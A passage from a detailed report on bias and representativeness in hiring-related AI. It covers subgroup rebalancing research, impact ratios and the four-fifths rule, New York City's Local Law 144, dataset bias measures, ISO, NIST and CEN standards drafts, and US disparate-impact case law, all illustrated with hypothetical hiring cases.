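*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these mixed results. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and bases its prediction on that list. If men and women with the same disease have similar representations, a rule learned from men also works for women. If the representations differ, the model needs training examples from both groups.

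They illustrate this with a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model worked equally well on red and green digits whatever the mix of colours in its later training. But its accuracy on digits above five, or on those below five, fell sharply when that training included few of them, because the model has to recognise a digit to classify it.

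Alloula and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the effect. Let ε be the distance between the two groups' representations among cases with the same label, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely separate. If a developer keeps the representations fixed and changes only the groups' shares in the training data, a group's accuracy can change by at most

2ε + the change in overall accuracy

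When the distance ε is close to zero, rebalancing is almost pointless. For larger distances, the limit is too loose to be very informative. For example, the distance between high and low digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 percentage points.

The stronger evidence comes from real data, where leaving images out of training had a larger effect the more they differed from the rest. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its later training included them. A skin model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from one source when its later training left that source out. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race did little, while balancing it by type of image raised average accuracy by about three points.

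These results do not show that a developer can safely leave a group out from the start, because most of the models had already trained on a random sample of the same data that included both groups before the groups' shares changed. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times larger. This may explain why Larrazabal and colleagues, whose networks had previously trained only on ordinary photographs, found that sex balance mattered more.

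### Adding data from elsewhere

The AI Act allows providers to combine datasets to make them representative, but records from another place can have a different base rate. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one American hospital and then added 1,000 from another, using 12 hospitals in all. At one hospital, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy for white and Black patients but mostly reduced it for patients of other ethnicities. Neither the increase in a group's share of the data nor the number of its records added reliably predicted whether the group would benefit. Each test used only 400 patients, so the results for small groups depend on few people.

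Accuracy was lowest where the model's predicted rate of an outcome differed most from the group's true rate. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when only 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. Developers can still check for this gap before adding data. Adding records and then adjusting the scores to match observed rates gave the best results.

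If the firm in Case B bought applications from a country whose schools had always admitted women, the file would contain more women, and more of them would hold the licence. A model that had to estimate who was licensed would then overrate the firm's own female applicants, much as it would after reweighing.

### Where to use scarce records

More women in the training file would help the firm most if schooling, previous jobs and other features indicate ability differently for women than for men. Better labels would help most if the managers misjudged women and the model can infer sex, which is easy because CVs contain many proxies for it. The firm should therefore check the labels before it pays to collect more applications.

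Ceccon and colleagues recommend prioritising testing over training when well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups are scarce. They also warn developers not to treat their findings as an excuse to neglect such groups. *Gender Shades* shows why testing needs these data, since programs that were 88% to 94% accurate overall misclassified up to a third of darker-skinned women. In Case C, the firm has good reason to recover the 360 missing applications even if they barely change the model, because 40 women are too few to measure how well the model works for women.

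In Case A, the firm would need a second label from another source as well as a larger test file. For example, people who did not make the original decisions could reassess a sample of old applications.

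## How auditors measure bias and representativeness

An auditor can quickly calculate from the firm's 1,000 hiring records whether men and women were equally successful and whether the file contains enough women. Both results depend on the population the auditor chooses for comparison, and neither shows whether the managers labelled the applicants correctly.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

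Auditors usually start with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The firm hired 25% of the women and 50% of the men, so the women's ratio is 0.25/0.50, or 0.5. American auditors apply the four-fifths rule to the ratio, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The firm would have needed to hire 160 women instead of 100 to reach 0.8 while still hiring 300 men.

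The ratio does not account for sample size, so auditors also test whether chance could explain the gap. In a file this large, a gap of 25 points is about eight standard errors from zero, which rules out chance. The two tests can disagree. If a firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but gaps of that size often arise by chance. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, although chance almost certainly did not produce the difference. The ratio can also obscure a large difference in rejection rates when most people pass. If a tool accepts 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, yet the tool rejects women four times as often as men.

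Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American enforcement actions and think that machine-learning research gives the four-fifths rule too much weight. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Courts generally want a gap to be both statistically and practically significant, with evidence that the challenged practice caused it. (The paper also credits the Supreme Court with endorsing the rule in *Griggs*, but the Court decided that case seven years before the agencies adopted the rule.)

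Chien and colleagues also identify a gap around "cascading" bias, where one system's output becomes another's input. For example, tenants in Massachusetts sued a screening company whose score relied partly on credit scores. Auditing tools one at a time can miss the combined effect. If two hiring tools in sequence each have an impact ratio of 0.85, both pass the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.72.

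The rule's official status is now doubtful. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines were still in effect but concluded that they were unlawful. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

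The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines too. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December. The disparate impact statute would remain in force after rescission, so workers could still sue. An auditor can therefore keep using 0.8 as a warning sign, but should not present it as a settled legal threshold.

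### Representative of whom

To test representativeness, the auditor compares women's share of the file, 40%, with their share of a reference population. Suppose Case B applies and women make up 50% of the town's adults, 45% of its workforce and 25% of its licence holders. The auditor can use the same populations to recalculate the impact ratio, by dividing the number of women hired by the number of women in the population and doing the same for men.

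| Reference population | Women's share | Women's share of the file (40%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 10 points too low | 0.33 |
| Local workforce | 45% | 5 points too low | 0.41 |
| Applicants | 40% | Matches | 0.50 |
| Licence holders | 25% | 15 points too high | 1.00 |

Compared with applicants, the file is perfectly representative but shows a large disparity, while compared with licence holders, it shows no disparity but contains far too many women. The file cannot pass both tests against any single population, because women are 40% of the file but only 25% of the people hired, and one population cannot match both figures. Even a ratio of 0.8 would require a reference population with no more than about 29% women, and the file would then over-represent women by at least 11 points.

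Case C gives the opposite result. The surviving file has 600 men and 40 women, and the firm hired half of each, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But women make up 6% of the file, compared with 40% of the applicants.

American courts have argued for decades over which comparison to use. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and said the racial makeup of the people in a job should instead be compared with that of the people qualified for it. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Court feared that relying on raw workforce figures would push employers towards racial quotas.

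In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted figures for the general population as evidence of disparate impact. Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards excluded about 41% of women and under 1% of men. Applicant figures could have hidden this disparity, because people who knew they were too small might never have applied.

Comparing the firm's hires with licence holders is reasonable if the job needs a licence. If that is in dispute, the comparison is circular because it leaves out people without a licence. For example, if Duke Power had counted only employees with a high-school diploma, its diploma rule would have appeared to exclude nobody.

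Statistical controls raise the same problem. Chien and colleagues describe how New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. The bank attributed individual decisions to factors such as income, debt and credit score, and a regression analysis found no disparate impact. An analysis that adjusts for such factors compares men and women with similar finances, so it doesn't explain why finances differ between men and women.

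Auditors may also lose a source of comparison figures. Large American employers have reported their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category since 1966. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end these reports and voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires auditors to calculate impact ratios. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

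If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The groups are the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories on the federal reporting form, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their group was unknown.

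The ratio measured at the median score can differ from the ratio in the employer's real decisions. In the earlier version of Case B, where applicants score 90%, 30% or 10%, the median is 30%. About 42% of the men and 12.5% of the women score above it, a ratio of 0.3. If the firm interviewed everyone who scored at least 30%, the real ratio would be 0.5.

Auditors must normally use "historical data", which the city's rules define as data from the tool's actual use. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why and describe where the test data came from.

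The firm's 1,000 records would not count as historical data, because managers made those decisions before the software existed. They are training data, which the law does not require anyone to examine. The auditor could use them as test data for the new model. If the model reproduced the managers' decisions, the published ratio would be 0.5 in both Case A and Case B.

The required calculations also leave out age, disability, accuracy and whether the tool measures anything the job needs. Chien and colleagues list a case in which the EEOC accused iTutor of using software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit limited to the city's categories could miss this. Auditors may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must report its size and selection rate. In Case C, they could omit the ratio for a group of 12 Black women among the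 640 people in the file.

Because the law sets no minimum ratio, the firm could publish its ratio of 0.5 and start using the software the next day without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The law therefore works mainly by giving applicants, journalists and lawyers figures they can act on, so it depends on employers publishing them.

### How employers have responded

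Few employers seem to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software does not "substantially assist" its decisions, and outsiders can't check whether that is true. The published audits are a poor sample of the tools in use, since employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them.

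Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When state auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

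### Three measures of bias in a dataset

Local Law 144 concerns what a tool does. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile" that instead describes the training data with three numbers, one each for missing people, wrong labels and proxies.

The first is the difference in group shares:

RD = (number in the advantaged group − number in the disadvantaged group) / total

The difference between the two groups' sizes, divided by their total, is (600 − 400)/1,000, or 0.2, for the firm's complete file and 560/640, or 0.875, for the file in Case C. Zero means the groups are the same size, but they may not be the same size in the population, so the auditor still has to choose a reference population to judge the result.

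The second measure looks for label bias by asking how well a model separates people with positive labels from people with negative ones. Write AUC(X, Y) for the probability that the model scores a random member of X above a random member of Y, counting ties as half. The difference in separability is

SD = ½ × [AUC(hired men, rejected women) − AUC(hired women, rejected men) + AUC(hired men, rejected men) − AUC(hired women, rejected women)]

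The first two terms compare men with women, and the last two compare people of the same sex. If managers wrongly rejected many good women, the rejected women will resemble the hired ones, and the model will have trouble telling them apart. A high SD is therefore a possible sign of label bias.

The third measure, sAUC, is the proxy score from the experiments with flipped labels, which runs from 0.5 (no proxies) to 1 (perfect ones):

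sAUC = AUC(men, women), using a second model's estimate of how likely each person is to be a man

Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by adding known faults to existing datasets. Each measure responded mainly to the fault it was meant to detect, though SD barely rose on the COMPAS data. The profile also helped somewhat in choosing repairs. Removing the strongest proxy made results much fairer on income data with strong proxies for marital status, but hardly changed them on employment data with weak proxies for race. The profile has no thresholds for deciding when a value is too high, so for now it is most useful for comparing datasets.

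The firm's file shows a more basic limit, which is that SD can be the same whether the labels are correct or wrong. In the version of Case B with scores of 90%, 30% and 10%, the four probabilities in SD are 0.936, 0.693, 0.867 and 0.800, which gives an SD of 0.155. Every label in Case B is correct. SD is positive because more men hold the licence, so hired men tend to score high and rejected women tend to score low. Case A has the same rows, so SD is again 0.155, although a quarter of the women have wrong labels.

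SD, like any other formula applied to the rows, cannot distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ, and Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to do so. A high SD gives the firm a reason to look for other evidence.

### Evidence from outside the file

The most direct evidence comes from blind re-rating, in which people who did not make the original decisions reassess a random sample of applications without seeing names or other obvious signs of sex. In Case A, a third of the 300 rejected women were qualified, and in Case B none were. If reviewers judge accurately, a random sample of ten of these applications is usually enough to tell the cases apart, because the chance of drawing no qualified woman in Case A is under 2%.

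The firm would need a larger sample to measure a mixture of the two cases. If 60 of the 300 rejected women were qualified, a review of 100 applications would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. The reviewers should also rate some rejected men, because a lenient reviewer would find "wrongly rejected" people in both groups. The method fails if reviewers share the managers' prejudices about something that remains visible, such as career breaks. For facts such as whether an applicant holds a licence, the official register is better evidence than a reviewer's rating.

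Later performance is harder to use, because the firm can observe it only for the people it hired. If managers held women to a higher standard, the women they hired might outperform the men, much as loans to women proved more profitable in the lending audit. But the averages can mislead if the men and women hired differ in other ways. In Case A, a pass-or-fail measure would show no difference between men and women, since everyone the firm hired was qualified. The firm could learn more by following rejected applicants who took similar jobs elsewhere, or by giving a few rejected applicants a paid trial.

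Auditors can test the managers directly by sending them paired applications, as in audit studies. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If the firm's managers judged 200 pairs of equally qualified men and women as they did in Case A, they would accept about 200 men and 100 women. In Case B, they would accept about as many women as men.

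Such a test shows how managers behave now, so it is weaker evidence about old records if different people made the decisions in them. Changing a name is also a weak test of software that infers sex from other features. Even if a test rules out Case A, the auditor would still need the schools' admission rules and records to explain why fewer women hold the licence.

Investigators often can't gather all this evidence. Chien and colleagues point out that academic methods usually assume complete training data, while companies under investigation may have poor records or withhold them. If only some years of a company's data survive, the audit's result can depend on which years. Chien and colleagues call for research on the minimum records an audit needs and on how to reconstruct old versions of a model.

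### Auditing without data on ethnicity

The firm knows its applicants' sex but may not know their ethnicity. Missing data of this kind can stop a discrimination case early. When customers accused the insurer Allstate of charging minorities more, the company held no data on policyholders' race, so the parties could not use its records to identify and notify everyone affected. By contrast, US law requires mortgage lenders to report data on applicants, and researchers used those public records to study racial disparities at credit unions. Borrowers later cited that research when they sued Navy Federal Credit Union.

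Where the data are missing, American auditors often infer ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the ethnic mix of people who share a surname in census data and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose half of the people with a certain surname belong to group X and half to group Y, and an applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4% of everyone in X and 1% of everyone in Y. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.02 for X and 0.005 for Y, so the applicant has an 80% chance of belonging to X. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Chien and colleagues note that a settlement between the Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook, specified a privacy-enhanced version of BISG for measuring whether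 housing advertisements reached different groups.

Errors in these estimates can hide discrimination. Suppose an employer hires 50% of one ethnic group and 25% of another, a ratio of 0.5. If a third of the people in each inferred group really belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to who was hired, the measured rates become 42% and 33%. The ratio rises to 0.8, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. For example, BISG may classify Black people in mostly white, wealthy areas as white, which makes the inferred Black group poorer than the real one.

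An auditor should therefore report a range instead of a single figure. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) developed a way to calculate the range of disparities consistent with the available data. If the range runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the auditor can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

Rules on inferring people's characteristics vary. New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 does not let auditors use inferred characteristics, so applicants who decline to state their ethnicity fall into the "unknown" category. This avoids misclassifying people, but the results may be misleading if those who decline fare differently from those who answer. In the EU, inferred ethnicity is probably sensitive data, as stated ethnicity is, so an auditor would have to meet the conditions of Article 4a before inferring it.

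## How standards bodies have defined the terms

When a law does not define a technical term, companies and auditors often turn to standards, which are written by committees of experts and usually voluntary. American, international and European bodies have worked on definitions of bias in AI, and some have also defined representativeness. Their definitions cover wrong labels and missing people fairly well. They are much less helpful in Case B, where accurate records reflect the effects of the schools' old rule, and mostly leave it to whoever builds the system to decide how to handle such records.

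### NIST's three categories

Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide bias in AI into three categories:

- Statistical and computational bias comes from systematic errors that arise when a sample does not represent the population.
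- Human bias is systematic error in how people think, for example when they interpret information to make a decision.
- Systemic bias comes from institutions whose rules and practices favour some groups over others, even if nobody involved is consciously prejudiced.

Case A is mainly human bias, because the managers misjudged women. Case B is systemic bias, which Schwartz and colleagues also call "historical bias". Case C is statistical bias. Only systemic bias creates a conflict with representativeness, because it can exist in a dataset that matches its population perfectly.

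Schwartz and colleagues conclude that no AI system can have zero risk of bias. They recommend managing the risk and checking before release that a system stays within limits set in advance. They also think developers concentrate too much on representative datasets and fair algorithms, and too little on the people and institutions around them. In Case B, a firm following that advice would look at the schools and the licence requirement as well as its file. But the three categories don't determine whether a firm that still has to train a model should alter accurate records. The guidance is voluntary and has no legal force.

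### Bias as any systematic difference

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* in 2021. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Treatment includes observing and representing people as well as making decisions about them.

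By this definition, every useful classifier is biased. Software that sorts applications has to treat some applicants differently from others, for example by preferring licence holders. ISO/IEC is therefore concerned only with "unwanted" bias, meaning bias that the system's objectives do not include. A bias can have positive, neutral or negative effects. A self-driving car that systematically mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants is biased, but this does no harm if the car avoids both equally well.

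Two of the report's other examples support opposite choices in Case B. One describes a hiring system whose developers deliberately favour one sex to compensate for data that reflect its historical under-representation in a profession. ISO/IEC classes this as a positive effect of bias. The other describes a university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications. ISO/IEC considers this fair as long as the university doesn't discriminate in deciding which qualifications are relevant. The firm could cite the university example to defend its original file, or the hiring system example to defend a correction. However, the hiring system applies its correction when it makes decisions, so it is closer to a separate cut-off for women than to reweighing the data, and in the EU it would face the same legal limits on positive action.

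The report warns in general terms that reducing societal bias can increase statistical bias, as reweighing does in Case B. ISO/IEC doesn't rank the two kinds of bias. It also declines to define fairness, because views of fairness vary with culture, generation and political opinion. It advises stating priorities and assumptions openly and choosing measures that fit them.

### Requirements for treating unwanted bias

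The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) turns some of these earlier ideas into requirements. It defines representativeness as a "qualitative assessment" of how closely a dataset's properties approximate the statistical properties of the target population. In this sense, a representative dataset is a miniature of that population. The target population is the people whose data the system will process, which for the firm means its applicants, not the town's residents or everyone with a licence.

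The draft also uses the term "coverage bias" for a dataset whose population differs from the population the model makes predictions about. Many machine-learning researchers use "coverage" in a different sense. A file with equal numbers of men and women could cover both sexes well in that sense and still have coverage bias as the draft defines it, because women make up only 40% of the firm's applicants.

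Test data must be representative, and so must training data unless the developer uses an algorithm specifically designed to learn from non-representative data. The distinction is sensible because testing on altered data can hide a model's failures among real applicants. However, it is unclear how the exception applies to reweighing, because the clause does not specify whether a developer should judge representativeness before or after weighting.

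Under the draft, a developer that finds "data bias" must consider adjusting the data, perhaps by making the number of examples in each category more even. The wording slightly favours representativeness, because it requires training data to be representative, subject to that exception, but only requires developers to consider an adjustment.

The definition of data bias covers properties of data that make a system perform better or worse for different groups. If the firm's file in Case B includes a column for the licence, its model makes no mistakes about either sex, so by this definition there is no data bias to treat. The conflict disappears, but only because the definition leaves out the disparity that supporters of correction care about.

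Other requirements depend on the developer's judgement. Developers must check the data for an "inappropriate imbalance" and decide which imbalances are inappropriate. They must set tolerances for errors before evaluating the system, and justify them. Tolerances for outputs must be numerical, but a firm could choose two percentage points or ten if it could defend the figure. If accuracy differs between groups, developers must disclose and explain the difference.

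The advice on labels would help in Case A, except that comparing labels from several people shows only whether they agree, not whether they are right. If every manager marked women down equally, they would agree almost perfectly. The draft also suggests adding examples whose correct label is already known, which could expose a prejudice that all the managers share.

### How the measures apply to the hiring records

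ISO/IEC's bias documents refer to another series, ISO/IEC 5259, for measures of data quality. The introductory part of that series is *Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Part 2 contains the measures, and Part 4 sets out a process for ensuring quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), an overview by the European standards bodies, relates the Part 2 measures to the AI Act's requirements.

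The series defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements for a specified context. So in Case A, the file's quality depends on whether the firm needs a record of its managers' decisions or a record of who could do the job.

According to ISO/IEC's 2024 draft on unwanted bias, developers can quantify representativeness by measuring a dataset's size, distribution or composition. For a yes-or-no model, they can also compare the ratio of positive to negative examples within each group.

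| | The firm's file | Applicants in Case A | Applicants in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positive to negative, men | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Positive to negative, women | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

"Positive" means hired when describing the file and qualified when describing the applicants. The file is representative on every row in Case B, but not on the last row in Case A. Calculating the ratio is therefore useful only if the firm knows the true figure for its applicants.

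### Two European drafts for Article 10

The European drafts matter more than the ISO and NIST documents because they could acquire legal effect. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. If the European Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

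*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) reports that the Commission's 2023 standardisation request covered the governance and quality of datasets, including procedures for finding and addressing biases and "potential for proxy discrimination". In a draft update in January 2025, the Commission told the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. It also set clearer limits on borrowing definitions from ISO, since some could conflict with the aims of the AI Act. ISO/IEC's definition of bias, for example, depends on what a system's objectives include, whereas Article 10 is concerned with biases that are likely to cause certain harms, whether or not anyone intended them.

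JTC 21 divided the work on Article 10 between two draft standards, marked "prEN" until they are final. CEN-CENELEC's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* (prEN 18284) covers how to create and manage datasets. According to its abstract, it will include metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, qualities that closely match those listed in Article 10(3). The other draft, prEN 18283, covers how to assess and treat bias in data and in the design of algorithms.

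James Davenport, convenor of the working group responsible for the dataset standard and the bias standard, presented their outlines in June 2025. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) describes the dataset standard as having separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, which include labels. Each chapter has a heading on debiasing that refers the reader to the bias standard, which separates methods that reduce bias in the data from methods that reduce the impact of bias.

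This structure suits two of the firm's cases. The missing applications in Case C are a fault in the raw data, and the wrong rejections in Case A are a fault in the annotations. Case B has neither fault, so the heading on reducing the impact of bias may be the most relevant to it, because the firm could change how it uses its records without altering them. The outlines list no step for checking whether a dataset is still representative after debiasing, so a provider could follow the reference from one standard to the other without learning how to reconcile them.

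Davenport also explained why the group was not standardising the exception for sensitive data, then in Article 10(5). The exception was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, the committee lacked expertise and earlier work to build on, and it was unclear how a standard could define a phrase like "strictly necessary". Providers must therefore interpret that test, now in Article 4a, without help from these standards.

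### Progress of the drafts

The work has taken longer than planned. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that in late 2025 the Commission attributed the delays mainly to a shortage of technical experts. The Commission also promised to check each standard it had requested before it went out for public comment. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that, after a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, the working group aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June.

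The bias draft opened for public comment in October 2026, and the German standards body lists an English version dated November 2026. The draft may still change a good deal. An earlier draft standard for the AI Act, on quality management, received 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes from national members in the consultation that closed in January 2026. The committee revised it, and the Commission cited the revised version in the Official Journal on 14 October, making it the first standard to support the Act. If the comment period for the bias draft ends early in 2027 and the later steps take as long as they did for the quality management standard, the Commission could end up citing it only shortly before the duties for recruitment software begin in December 2027.

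### Unwanted by whom

According to the abstract in the German listing, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), prEN 18283 includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This is a problem because a company may want a pattern that the law forbids, or at least want something that produces it.

For example, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation in which Facebook showed French advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The advertisements did not target either sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both found the system discriminatory. Facebook's owner, Meta, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most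 interested in an advertisement, which would mean the system was working as its provider specified.

The abstract doesn't necessarily exclude such cases, because the word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias and the sentence ends with "in the context of the AI Act". Napolitano also reports that providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex and ethnic origin. A provider probably could not avoid the standard by declaring a bias wanted, but it has considerable freedom over how to measure the bias.

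According to Napolitano, the draft recognises that a provider cannot optimise every measure of bias at once. For each risk, the provider must choose a measure and justify it, and must fix its tolerances before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation. (This is different from the three-number "Data Bias Profile" of Ceccon and colleagues.)

The result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose that, in the version of Case B where applicants score 90%, 30% or 10%, the firm shortlists everyone who scores 90% and sets a tolerance of five points.

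| Measure | Men | Women | Gap | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | 90% | 90% | 0 points | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | 75% | 45% | 30 points | No |
| Demographic parity | 42% | 13% | 29 points | No |

The same shortlist passes on one measure and fails badly on the others. Fixing the tolerance in advance stops the firm from adjusting it to fit the results, but a firm that knows its data could still guess which measure it would pass. Much therefore depends on how strictly authorities examine the justification.

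The draft is stricter about the burden of proof. Providers must show through tests that a system is acceptable, and may not presume that it is until someone proves otherwise. In Case C, the file has too few women to show this, so the firm would have to recover more of the missing applications. The rules on bias would therefore push it towards representative data. The draft requires providers to test their data and their system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

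Napolitano does not describe a rule for cases where reducing bias would make the data less representative. A provider in Case B would apparently have to decide for itself and explain its decision.

### Whether standards bodies should decide

Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act hands difficult moral questions to standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical. They describe a dilemma that other critics have raised. The bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but they may never find consensus among groups with different interests, because experts still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. A vague standard would give providers little guidance, and a detailed one could not suit every system and use. Davis and Schmidt add that the existing ISO/IEC specification and the European overview avoid the question of what bias is.

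Davis and Schmidt also present the case for the EU's approach, remarking that it is easier to criticise the decision to rely on standards bodies than to find an alternative. Legislators deliberately kept the Act general and technology-neutral so that faster-moving bodies could work out the details. European committees have an advantage over ISO because EU fundamental rights guide their choices and they don't need worldwide agreement. Following a harmonised standard gives a provider more legal certainty, but it creates only a presumption of compliance.

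The presumption covers only the requirements of the AI Act, so a court hearing a discrimination claim would not have to accept the firm's chosen measure as an answer. The Commission also decides whether to cite a standard, which gives a public institution some control. But most providers will probably prefer following a standard to designing their own route to compliance, and Napolitano expects the standards' interpretation of fairness to shape what compliance means.

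If her account of the draft is right, the criticism needs some adjustment, because the committee has left most of the moral question to providers instead of answering it itself. This keeps engineers from choosing one idea of fairness for all of Europe, but it gives the choice to companies with a commercial interest in the result. Providers assess most high-risk systems for uses such as employment and credit themselves, without an outside audit before release.

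Outsiders also have difficulty following the process because JTC 21's projects are confidential while they are under way. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness about drafting would not by itself reveal how companies apply the finished standard. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A licensed woman missing from the firm's shortlist would have no right to know in advance that the firm had chosen predictive parity, or that it had found a 30-point gap on another measure.

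## Whether a corrected output is a false one: the dispute in the United States

The European drafts let a provider correct for bias if it can justify its choices. In the United States, the federal government argues that some corrections make an AI system's output false, and that a company deceives its customers if it sells such a system without telling them. This argument depends on what the company claims about its system. American discrimination law also limits corrections, whatever the company claims, because helping one group can mean treating members of another less favourably.

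### Griggs and the duty to justify a requirement

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the source of the disparate impact doctrine, concerned general intelligence tests as well as the high school diploma requirement. The 1960 census showed that in North Carolina, where Duke Power operated, 34% of white men but 12% of Black men had finished high school, after decades of segregated and inferior schooling.

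Those figures were accurate, so *Griggs* resembles Case B. The Supreme Court struck down the diploma requirement rather than treating people without a diploma as though they had one. It noted that employees without diplomas who had started before the rule were performing well.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, describes three stages of a claim. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question" and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

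In Case A, a rejected woman could show that the firm's model selects women at half the rate of men. The firm would struggle at the second stage, since imitating managers who misjudged women is not a business need. In Case B, the firm could point to the licence. If the law requires one for the job, the claim would probably fail, unless the firm was estimating who held a licence when it could have asked.

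### Ricci and corrections that take race or sex into account

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer may do to avoid a disparate impact claim. New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to decide which firefighters to promote, and white candidates did better than the others. The city feared such a claim and threw the results away. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

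The Court held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Because a gap in pass rates is not enough, New Haven also needed strong evidence that its exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

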